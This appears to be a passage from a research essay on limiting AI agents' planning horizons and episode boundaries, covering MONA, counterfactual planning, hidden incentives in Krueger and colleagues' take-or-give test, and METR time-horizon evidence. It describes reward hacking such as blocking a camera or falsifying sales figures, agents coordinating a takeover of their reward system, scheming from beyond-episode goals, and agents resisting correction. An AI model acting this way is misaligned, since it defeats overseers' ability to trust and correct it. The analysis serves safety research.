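Setting h to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the episode gives ordinary training. At values in between, the agent has a rolling horizon inside an episode that still has a fixed end. Farquhar and colleagues say that h trades safety against performance, because a higher setting usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks.

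The researchers tested different horizons in Camera Dropbox. When the approval was poor, agents with very short horizons often failed to deliver any box. With longer horizons they delivered one, as intended, and with even longer horizons they blocked the camera. With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough to succeed. As the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon, but even with large errors some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

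The longest safe horizon depends on how complicated the hack is. In another version of the grid world, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started to cheat. In a real job, nobody knows how many steps the simplest hack takes. If the shop agent can falsify its sales figures in two actions, a horizon of a few actions is too long, however long the episode lasts.

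MONA's protection also depends on the size of each step. If the shop agent works all morning before anyone evaluates it, it can carry out an elaborate hack within a single step, and MONA does not protect against that. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous.

### Why there is no general proof

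There is no proof that a shorter horizon always makes an agent safer, and a longer one does not always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues show the second point with an example in which an agent makes one choice, between an upper and a lower path, and then collects three rewards. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91.

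These rewards would produce that result:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total after one | Total after two | Total after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

The more short-sighted agent does better by luck, because the path that looks better after one step is also better after three. An agent that looked all three steps ahead would choose the upper path too. An agent that plans over the whole episode always earns at least as much as one that plans over part of it, but among agents that plan over only part, one with a longer horizon can earn less.

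The same kind of luck can lead a short-sighted agent into a hack that spans several days. Suppose the shop agent plans only an hour ahead. On Monday it gives itself administrator access to the accounting system because this makes the next hour's refunds quicker. On Friday afternoon, an hour before its reward is due, it finds that it can use this access to add false sales, and does so.

A proof that a horizon of h steps rules out every hack longer than h steps would have to exclude such cases, which would require strong assumptions about the environments the agent might meet. Nobody can check those assumptions for an agent on the open internet. When h is above 1, rewards beyond the agent's present window can also influence its current choice indirectly. They affect what it will do, for example, three steps from now, which in turn affects which action is best now.

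Farquhar and colleagues argue that stumbling into a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, because few real strategies look good, do harm and happen to bring some benefit at every stage. That seems right for elaborate deceptions, but it is less reassuring about an agent acquiring access, money and information, which are useful for almost any task in the next hour and for most hacks later.

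### A planner that never looks beyond N steps

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with a rolling horizon of N steps and no episode boundary. At each step, the agent uses what it has learned to build a model of the future that stops after N steps, finds the best policy in that model and takes the policy's first action. The model is deliberately wrong, since the real world continues after step N. Holtman calls planning with such a model "counterfactual planning".

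The design rules out any investment in new abilities that pays off only after more than N steps. If N is 24 hours, the agent would not spend three days writing software that saves time next week, or buy computers that take a month to repay their cost. It also would not accept a week of worse results to gain someone's trust.

Holtman claims that limiting an agent's planning horizon to N steps has three safety benefits. People who monitor the agent can ignore plans that take longer than N steps, so they have less to work out. Designers can be less careful about what the reward function implies for the distant future. In an all-out conflict, people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness, for example by preparing a countermeasure that takes effect after N steps, since the agent would give up nothing now to prevent it.

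Holtman offers a design and an argument but no experiment on this agent. The argument also depends on the reward function. If the shop agent received a reward every hour in proportion to the cash it held, it would gather money day after day without planning beyond tomorrow. MONA's approval could discourage this if the overseer objected, but Holtman's planner has no overseer judging its individual actions.

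### Agents that care about one action at a time

MONA shortens the horizon that training rewards, but a model's own goals might still extend over the whole episode. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical model with shorter-horizon goals, called a "return-on-the-action seeker." Training reinforces each action according to the return that follows it, and whenever this model acts, it seeks only the return credited to that action. When it chooses an action on Monday, it disregards how well training will reward its actions on Tuesday.

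If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, nobody could tell this model from an on-episode reward seeker in ordinary work. Suppose the shop agent takes 500 actions and then gets 80 points on Friday. Without discounting, training credits each action with 80 points, so whatever is best for one action is best for all of them. Both models would run the shop equally well. Both would also be equally willing to falsify the sales figures, since that would raise the score that all their actions share.

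Models that care about a single action and models that care about the whole episode can behave differently once training rewards actions separately, as MONA does. Redwood Research thinks MONA favours the first kind, though it could also produce a model with a mix of other motives. To avoid the loss of performance, Redwood Research suggests using MONA to train the model to care about each action's return, then setting the overseer's approval to zero, or close to it, when the model does real work. Each action's return would then equal the final reward, so the model would pursue that reward as effectively as an on-episode reward seeker does. However, the overseer's approval would no longer restrain it from multi-step reward hacking.

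The hope is that a takeover would be harder for a model that cares only about the reward for its current action. A takeover would require many actions, and the early ones would carry risk for the benefit of later ones. Once the model controlled the reward system, it would no longer have to give every action the same reward. It could give the maximum to its final actions and nothing to the earlier ones. A model that foresaw this when choosing an early action would have no reason to help with the takeover.

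Philosophers know this problem as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the man will pay him once they reach town, but by then a selfish man has no reason to pay. If the driver can predict this, he will leave the man there. There is also a free-rider problem. If the agent expects a share of the gains at every step, then at each step it has a reason to leave the risks to other steps.

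Redwood Research does not find this argument very reassuring. A model that controlled its own reward system could reward the actions of its earlier instances while giving up almost nothing. If it had even a slight regard for those instances, or a habit of keeping bargains that require little of it, they might expect to be rewarded and so cooperate. How soon a takeover would be worthwhile within one episode is a separate question.

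### How good is the overseer's foresight?

The main reply to the case for a short horizon is that MONA moves the difficulty from the agent's plans to the overseer's predictions. The overseer has to know which actions will help later, and has to know it without waiting to see. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce the approval, from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the job personally and approves of actions that would help.
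2. The overseer judges how useful the action is if the agent carries on with the job.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the job, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator, and the overseer scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the job in reality, and the overseer passes the final reward back to each action.

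The first of these is so strict that the agent can learn only what the overseer could have planned. The last is the same as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues used the second in their main experiments and expect it to be the best choice in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have thought of.

They also showed that hacking can return when approval depends on results. In the loan task, they scored each summary by giving it to an untrained copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision, which resembles the fourth method. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though it was trained one step at a time, because the signals led the copy to better-scoring decisions. A prediction market could fail in a similar way if traders noticed the hidden signals and bet on a high reward.

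Follow-up experiments on learned approval appear to be scarce. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples. The approval was the predicted chance of the intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking, each estimated by its own simple statistical model. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about MONA.

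Heath's training runs were also very short, lasting between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Most configurations were run only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the hacking back. Heath's figures for ordinary training and standard MONA come from the original team's data, so they are not an independent test.

Approval could also lead the agent to care about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith's worry about short episodes graded on predicted long-term results applies to MONA, since an agent that earns approval for helping next month's business may come to care about next month. An overseer could avoid this by approving only of what helps before Friday, but would then have to ignore some of the most useful things the agent could do.

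## The case against any boundary, and what day-long and week-long episodes give up

A good shop manager spends part of every week on work that brings benefits much later, such as correcting the stock records or getting to know a new supplier. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the most useful agents will not have episodes at all. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

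### One continuing stream

Silver and Sutton observe that language models have mostly worked in short episodes, with little carried over from one conversation to the next. Such a model can't adapt over time and aims only for results within the current exchange. People and animals live in one stream of experience that lasts for years, and Silver and Sutton think powerful agents should too. They imagine a health assistant that tracks someone's sleep and diet for months, a tutor that works with a student for years, and a science agent that searches for a new material. Each would sometimes take steps that bring no benefit or even do some harm at first, because they help later.

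They also object to rewards that depend on a person judging an action before seeing its results, as MONA's overseer does. They argue that such rewards usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the judge fails to appreciate. They prefer rewards based on actual results, such as a student's exam results or a material's measured strength, and many of these take months to arrive.

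Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten aims for an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted lifetime. The first is that the agent never stops learning, isn't told where tasks begin and end, and acts in a world that nobody resets. A reset can refill a resource the agent has used up or rescue it from a bad position, so the agent doesn't see the full consequences of its actions. Meinert and colleagues accept that episodes make learning easier and more stable, since developers can repeat a task from the same starting point. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent meets all ten aims. Agents without episodes are still mostly an ambition, so nobody can compare how well they perform against bounded agents.

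Their objection to resets applies only partly to the shop agent. The episode boundary resets the agent's reward count but not the world, so the shop's customers, stock and debts are still there on Monday morning.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene. But they expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour worries people, and change it. People could gradually correct a bad reward function, such as one for making paperclips, long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. And real-world trials take time, which may slow AI systems that improve themselves.

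The first two benefits depend on the agent accepting correction. If it counts reward over its whole future and expects a new reward function to make its present aims harder to achieve, it has a reason to prevent the change. Silver and Sutton say perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and they offer no experiment on this point. Real-world trials would slow down an agent with week-long episodes just as much.

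### Work that pays off after Friday

The most obvious loss from a boundary is work whose benefits arrive after the episode ends. Suppose the shop's stock records contain errors. Correcting them takes the agent a day and costs the shop $500 in sales that week, but saves $100 in every later week. If the agent corrects them in the first week of the year, the shop saves $5,100 by year's end.

An agent with week-long episodes will never correct the records, because in every week correcting them loses it $500 and leaving them loses it nothing. An agent with ten-week episodes would correct them in any of the first four weeks, when at least six weeks of savings remain. It would ignore a similar problem that appeared in week six, because four weeks of savings come to only $400. A longer episode therefore gets some maintenance done, but the agent still neglects maintenance towards the end.

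The owner can recover more by rewarding the work before the episode ends, as with the documentation in the billing job. The shop still loses maintenance that nobody thinks to request or that nobody can check by Friday.

Perfect episode-level myopia would also remove the agent's concern about harm that occurs after the episode ends. Carlsmith points out that when a laboratory trains a model to be harmless, it wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The training may use very short episodes, but the laboratory wants the model's concern to extend far beyond them. Carlsmith suggests that people could prevent long-term harm by thinking through the effects of the agent's actions for themselves, but this would protect them only from effects they can foresee.

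### Learning from one job to the next

An agent with an episode boundary can still learn from the past. BoMAI remembers earlier episodes, and developers can update the shop agent's weights every Friday. But the agent has no reason to find things out for use in later episodes. Suppose a trial order from a new supplier would cost $50 extra this week, with an even chance of revealing a source that saves $20 a week for a year. The order is clearly worth placing, but an agent that counts only this week's reward won't place it.

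*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well current agents carry lessons from one job to another. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent learns by saving information outside the model, such as notes and reusable procedures. The exam has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one professional role. Later assignments build on what the agent learned in earlier ones, and the agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next.

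The best of 17 systems was Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5. Even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure, it passed only 47.7% of assignments and completed all five assignments in only 23.3% of tasks. Across all systems, the feedback and second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

These figures suggest that today's agents are some way from the assistant Silver and Sutton describe, which gets steadily better at its job over months. They don't measure how much an agent would lose if it couldn't learn between jobs, because an agent can fail an assignment either because it forgot a lesson or because the assignment is hard, and an early failure also makes it lose every later assignment in the series. Letting a bounded agent keep notes would preserve some of this learning, though notes can weaken the boundary.

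### Jobs longer than the episode

Some jobs don't fit in a week-long episode. Moving the shop to a new warehouse might take four months. The owner could lengthen the episode, or divide the move into weekly pieces and grade each one.

Carlsmith argues that dividing up a long job can work surprisingly well. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes the next step and cares only about the reward for that proposal. If the person can recognise a good next step, the AI earns the most reward by proposing one. It proposes further steps as circumstances change, so the person ends up following a plan that extends over a year, although the AI never cared about anything beyond the next reward.

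This works only if recognising a good step is much easier than thinking of one. If the person can't tell good steps from bad, the AI will produce plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith considers such plans less dangerous than ones designed to help an AI take over. He thinks much of AI safety research could be done this way, since people can judge a research paper, a bug report or a short experiment fairly quickly. He also accepts that agents trained directly on long-term goals might perform better, and that developers might therefore build them.

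### A task for every horizon

No fixed planning limit is long enough for every task. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) proves a version of this for agents that choose experiments.

Suppose a laboratory wants to answer a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence. It has a test that costs 1 unit and gives the right answer 51% of the time, so it would need about 5,600 tests on average. It could instead build an instrument in four stages, at 10 units each, and then pay 1 unit for an exact answer, for a total of 41 units. The laboratory would learn nothing about the answer during those four stages.

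Suppose the same decision falls to a planner that looks three steps ahead and scores each action by the information it will bring within those steps, relative to its cost. In three steps, the planner could complete three stages of the instrument but would learn nothing. It therefore scores the first stage as spending 10 units for no information, and runs the cheap test instead. It faces the same choice after each test, so it never starts building.

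Hassoon and Dredze show that an instrument with d + 1 stages always has this effect for a planner that looks d steps ahead. Making the cheap test less accurate can increase the planner's costs without limit, while the instrument's cost stays the same. An episode boundary can cause a similar failure. An agent whose reward comes after seven days gains nothing by starting on an instrument that takes eight days to build.

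Any fixed horizon is too short for some task, but a planner with a long enough horizon could solve that same task. A planner that looked five steps ahead, for example, would see the exact answer at the end of the four stages. Hassoon and Dredze say that they constructed their tasks to make the planner fail, and that they haven't shown such long chains to be common in real science. Their proof also doesn't cover planners that get separate credit for acquiring useful tools. For example, an overseer who knew what the instrument was for could approve of each stage, and the agent would then build it.

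Even a little look-ahead can help a great deal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove that an agent choosing each step by an immediate score can do arbitrarily badly, and that comparing more candidate plans by the same score doesn't fix the problem, though looking one step ahead does in some tasks. They also tested language models on questions that required following several links through a database of facts. Accuracy fell as the number of links grew, but more slowly for agents that looked ahead. All the methods did equally well when the agents were forced to take the right first step, and all failed when the agents were forced to take a tempting wrong one. These results support some look-ahead over none, but don't show whether an agent needs an hour of it or a week.

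In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much look-ahead a range of tasks needs. Their method tries every sequence of the next k actions. From each resulting position, it plays randomly to the end of the episode many times and averages the scores. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average. The "effective horizon" combines k with the number of random playouts needed to find the best action.

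In most of the 155 video games and grid worlds they tested, which had episodes of 10 to 200 steps, the effective horizon was far shorter than the episode. In 104 of the 155, k = 1 was enough, so an agent could play perfectly by choosing whichever action led to the best average score when followed by random play. A shorter horizon leaves far fewer action sequences to search. With four possible actions at each step, there are 256 sequences of four actions but about 10³⁰ sequences of fifty.

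The random playouts run to the end, so an action still gets credit for a reward 200 steps later, even if the agent plans only one step carefully. The finding is that an agent often doesn't need a detailed plan for the distant future. It doesn't show that the agent can ignore distant rewards, or that most tasks need only short episodes. It therefore supports a week-long episode with rough planning more than a one-hour episode. The environments were also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same position always had the same result, while the shop's customers are less predictable.

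### Ninety days of training

Long episodes also make training slower. A developer who has 90 days and updates the model only after complete week-long episodes can fit in 12 rounds of training. Running 1,000 copies of the agent at once produces more data in each round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

| Episode length | Rounds in sequence | Episodes with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2,160 | 2,160,000 |
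| One day | 90 | 90,000 |
| One week | 12 | 12,000 |
| 30 days | 3 | 3,000 |
| One year | 0 | 0 |

The number of rounds matters because some lessons build on others. The shop agent may have to learn how to get a reply from suppliers before it can learn to negotiate with them. Running a thousand copies teaches it nothing about negotiation if none of them gets a reply. The developer could start a new batch of episodes every day and update the model daily after the first week. But each update would use episodes that began a week earlier, so a lesson would still take a week to affect the next attempt.

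In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily after about 500 training steps. Five hundred week-long rounds, run one after another, would take more than nine years. The comparison is rough, since developers can make several updates from one round of data. They can also save time when the agent works faster than a person or when simulated customers reply at once, but they can't speed up a real delivery or a real customer's decision to return a purchase.

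A single reward at the end is also less informative when the episode is long, a pattern Chen and colleagues found across the research they surveyed. If the shop agent takes 500 actions and gets one score on Friday, the score doesn't show which actions helped. Researchers have responded by rewarding individual steps. Chen and colleagues warn that if the training rewards and the later tests are based on the same mistaken idea of progress, the tests may not reveal the mistake.

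Training on complete episodes is impractical for goals a year away. In Carlsmith's example of an agent meant to raise a company's profit over the next year, the developer would have to let it act, wait a year, reward it, and repeat this many times. The developer could instead use short episodes and reward actions that appear to lead to long-term profit.

An assessor who rewards actions for their likely effects in ten years is training the agent to think ten years ahead, even if each episode lasts an hour. The agent may learn only to impress the assessor, and care nothing about profit. If it does come to care about long-term profit, it has a beyond-episode goal, which brings a risk of scheming, and the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead it cares. In that case, the developer has recovered the lost usefulness by giving up the indifference that the boundary was supposed to provide.

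Even without a boundary, Silver and Sutton's agent would have to wait a year to see next year's profits. In the meantime it would learn from its own estimates of future reward, which it would improve with experience. So it would rely on predictions about the distant future, as an agent with bounded episodes does, but it would learn to make them itself instead of getting them from a human assessor.

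### How long agents already work unaided

A day-long boundary gives up little today if agents can't yet do longer jobs. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and estimates their time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 50% of the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports estimates of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

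METR's figures measure hours of human work, not the agent's running time or the length of its training episodes. A model might train on ten-minute episodes and then spend an hour on a job that takes a person 12 hours, so the figures can't show how long an episode it would need for that job.

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, but beyond that, difficulty rose with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The step from a day to a week could be harder or easier than the trend suggests.

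METR's tasks also differ from running a shop. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. The shop agent has to deal with suppliers and a limited budget, and a mistake on Monday may still cause trouble on Thursday.

In November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI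 ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Estimates from real work inside AI companies are much lower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may exist because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the project might finish up to ten times sooner. The OpenAI figure also depends on Naam's assumptions, because he adjusted it upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

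There is less evidence about how long agents run. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a complete workplace chat app. A task that long would not fit in a day-long episode but would fit easily in a week-long one. This is a company's account of one project, and it doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

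METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found much of the benefit came from people using models as research assistants, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. People who check an agent's work several times a day have already divided it into short pieces, so a boundary at the end of each piece might make the agent only slightly less useful.

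### How much usefulness a long episode keeps

Nobody yet knows how much a boundary gives up, because none of these studies trained the same model with and without one and compared the results on the same jobs.

Day-long episodes plausibly keep most of what current agents can do on self-contained software tasks that someone can check at the end. METR's 12-hour estimate is for a model that succeeds only half the time, and agents often work faster than people. Week-long episodes leave more room for growth, but that room may not last. In recent years the time horizon has doubled about every four months, and at that rate it would grow from 12 hours of human work to a 40-hour working week in about seven months. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can already do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, though Naam thinks such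 figures badly overstate what models achieve in real work.

The evidence doesn't support the same claim about running a business, maintaining software for years or directing a research programme. Much of the value of that work appears months later, so a boundary could sacrifice a lot of it. Current agents seem weak at such open-ended work, though, so a boundary may rule out something they can't yet do well. This may be partly because developers find it hard to train agents on slow results. If so, a boundary will sacrifice more as developers solve that problem.

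How much value an episode boundary gives up depends largely on how much useful work people can recognise and reward before its benefits arrive. Its safety benefit depends on whether the boundary holds in training, in the agent's goals and in use, how soon seeking power becomes worthwhile within an episode, and whether the agent lets someone stop it midway. Advocates of no boundary, of a long bounded episode, and of a short horizon inside such an episode disagree about all of these.

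## Whether training rewards anything after the episode ends

Even if a developer rewards the shop agent every Friday and starts a new count each Monday, training can still favour sacrificing this week's sales for next week's. To find where the incentivized episode ends, the developer has to check every way that later results can affect the model's weights.

What people call an episode is a poor guide to whether training rewards anything after it ends. Language models learn to predict text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, but Carlsmith points out that training also shapes the model's computation at one token to help it predict later tokens. A developer who called each prediction an episode would therefore be wrong to assume that the model never prepares for anything beyond the next token.

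### Take or give

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a simple test of whether training rewards giving up points now for more points later. Each step of the test can be thought of as a day. Each day, the agent chooses between taking, which earns it half a point more that day, and giving, which makes the next day's agent a full point better off. The agent can't see what the previous day's agent did.

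| | Takes today | Gives today |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's agent took | −½ | −1 |
| Previous day's agent gave | ½ | 0 |

An agent that always gives earns 0 a day, while one that always takes earns −½. But on any single day, taking earns more reward than giving, whatever the agent has inherited. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to count only today's reward. It passes the test if it learns to take, even though taking earns less in the long run, because the test measures whether the agent ignores rewards from later days.

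Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learner acts as if it weren't there. In this test, giving always raises later rewards, so the episode boundary can hide that incentive but not remove it. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the rewards stay the same.

### Why policy gradients learn to take

Policy-gradient methods let the agent act, then make each action more or less likely according to the reward credited to it. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, almost never learned to give.

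The reason is a cancellation. Let p be the probability that the agent takes. The average push towards taking is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (reward for taking − reward for giving)

Taking yields ½ more reward than giving, whether the previous day's agent gave (½ − 0 = ½) or took (−½ − (−1) = ½). An inherited gift adds one point to both rewards, so it doesn't change the difference, and training always pushes the agent towards taking.

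This holds even if the agent understands the arrangement and is able to give. If it gives on Monday, training credits that action with a lower reward. The gift produces an extra point on Tuesday, but training credits that point to whatever the agent does on Tuesday. If the agent takes that day, the extra point reinforces taking.

Carlsmith was unsure what happens when the agent doesn't know what it has inherited and training strengthens actions that earn more than expected. A policy of giving leads to more days that start with a gift, and so to more days when the agent earns more than expected. But this strengthens whichever action the agent happens to choose that day, so on average the effect cancels as before, although chance could push the agent the wrong way for a while.

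The same reasoning applies to the shop's stock records. Correcting them saves money in every later week, regardless of what the agent does in those weeks. If training credits each action only with rewards up to Friday, those later savings never make the agent more likely to correct the records. This protection disappears if the algorithm adds an estimate of later reward at the cut-off, as the algorithm did for the one-legged robot that kept hopping past step 200.

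### How Q-learning sometimes learns to give

Q-learning estimates the reward each action will bring and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. In this experiment the discount factor was zero, so the estimate was the average reward the action had earned so far. The agent acted at random 10% of the time.

If the agent were equally likely to have received a gift before giving as before taking, taking would average 0 and giving −½, so the agent would take. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action. Most of its giving follows a day of giving and earns 0, while most of its taking follows a day of taking and earns −½. Each action's average therefore also reflects what the agent did the day before. When taking starts to look better, the agent switches to it and earns ½ on the first day because it gave the day before. After that it earns −½ a day, and the average for taking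 falls until giving looks better again.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent gave most of the time, with both estimates staying near −0.07. In the other runs it learned to take. The giving persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, the researchers had given the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from taking and made sure it inherited a gift on the first day. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to take. We therefore shouldn't expect the same one-in-three failure rate elsewhere, but the runs do show that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

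### How selection between agents rewards giving

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues trained each learner with REINFORCE between these rounds and scored it by its reward on the last day of each interval.

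A learner that has given throughout the interval scores 0 on the last day, and one that has taken throughout scores −½. REINFORCE pushes each learner towards taking, but the copying spreads the weights of learners that give. Large populations often learned to give, especially when the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to include a learner that gives unusually often, and short intervals allow more rounds of copying.

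Some populations learned to give even when the interval was a single day, so selection over a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the same correlation as in Q-learning also contributes, since a learner that gives today probably gave yesterday too. A learner that switches to taking gets the best score for one day and is worth copying, but the next day it inherits nothing and falls behind.

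To separate the two explanations, they replaced the copying with a second REINFORCE process that maximised total reward over the last few days of each interval. This led to giving only when that process counted more than one day. Q-learning supports the other explanation, because it has the correlation but no second process.

They also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender was meant to predict what readers would click on, but it could make this easier by changing readers' interests or driving some of them away. Population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed the readers faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a weak agent could pass a test that a stronger agent, trained the same way, would fail.

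### Swapping agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner gives on Monday, another learner gets the benefit and scores better in the next comparison, so the copying no longer favours giving.

In the take-or-give test, swapping reduced giving to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with one-day intervals, where learners still gave as much as 20% of the time. Swapping also kept every Q-learning agent from giving more than half the time. But it didn't noticeably reduce the changes in readers on the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the site diverge and need different recommendations.

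For week-long episodes, a developer could move agents between shops every Monday. This would bring the same difficulty, because an agent trained in a bookshop might do badly in a pharmacy. Moving them also works against selection only if the agents are competitors with different weights. If a single network runs every shop, a gift always goes to another copy of that network.

### Choosing the best agent after the fact

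A developer can create the same kind of selection without population-based training. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of the shop agent with rewards that stop on Friday. It then runs each version for ten weeks and keeps the one with the highest sales in week ten. A version that happened to correct its stock records in week one sells $100 more a week than an otherwise identical version that didn't. The company is therefore more likely to keep the version that made the correction, even though no reward in training favoured it.

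Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from ordinary weight updates. Picking one version out of 20 provides at most about 4.3 bits, and it can only favour behaviour that some version already shows. Copying the winner, training 20 variations of it and repeating this many times would be much closer to population-based training. Researchers also select when they try several training methods and keep the one whose agents do best later, but Carlsmith considers this form of selection too weak to matter much when estimating the risk of scheming.

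Some training methods deliberately span several episodes. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a language model attempts the same task several times. The environment resets after each attempt, or episode, but the transcript of earlier attempts stays in the model's context window. Rewarding a model for its total score across such a series encourages it to sacrifice an early attempt to learn something useful for later ones. The incentivized episode is then the whole series, even though the environment resets after each attempt.

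### Retraining on data the agent has influenced

A system can also acquire a long horizon through repeated retraining. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses recommender systems that choose one item at a time according to a long-term measure. In 2016, for example, YouTube chose videos by how much viewing time they were expected to add over a user's whole session. Each choice looks short-sighted because the system just picks the video with the highest prediction.

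Retraining changes this. Suppose the shop agent chooses which message to send a customer by predicting how much the customer will spend in the next 30 days. At first, it predicts $30 after a discount code and $28 after a buying guide, so it sends the code. The guide looks worse only because the agent has been following it with badly chosen messages. After retraining, the agent chooses better follow-ups, and customers who get the guide spend $40. The next round of retraining raises the agent's prediction for the guide to $40, so it starts sending the guide first.

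Each round estimates the long-term results of the current policy, then uses those estimates to improve it. This is a standard reinforcement-learning procedure called policy iteration. Carroll and colleagues show that it converges on the policy that maximises the long-term measure if the estimates are accurate enough. The system then plans as well as one trained directly on that measure, even though it only ever picks the highest number.

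Retraining can extend the agent's planning horizon only as far as the outcome it predicts. If the shop agent predicts sales up to Friday, retraining can't make it plan for the following month, but if it predicts whether a customer will still be buying in six months, its effective horizon is six months. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users' behaviour changes over time, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder their results. It isn't known how much these complications weaken the effect.

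Retraining a model on data it has influenced doesn't always lead to long-term optimisation. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes a "performatively stable" model, which retraining leaves unchanged, from a "performatively optimal" one, which has the lowest error after accounting for its own influence on the data. Suppose the shop orders stock according to a sales forecast, and the stock on its shelves affects what it sells. A stable forecast correctly predicts the sales that result from its own orders. A different forecast might make sales steadier and so easier to predict, but ordinary retraining doesn't search for it, because each round treats the latest data as given. Retraining isn't even guaranteed to reach a stable forecast except under certain conditions, usually that small changes to the model have little effect on the data. How far retraining encourages long-term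 optimisation therefore depends largely on whether the system only predicts or also chooses actions to raise the number it predicts.

Language models are increasingly part of such loops. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points to "self-evolving" systems, in which the current model helps generate and select the data for its further training. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues tested a simple version with a small model, Qwen3 4B. The model attempted 1,000 planning puzzles of one kind, and the researchers trained the next generation on the answers that a checker marked correct. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block-stacking and box-pushing puzzles as at the start, and about five times as many Mars rover puzzles.

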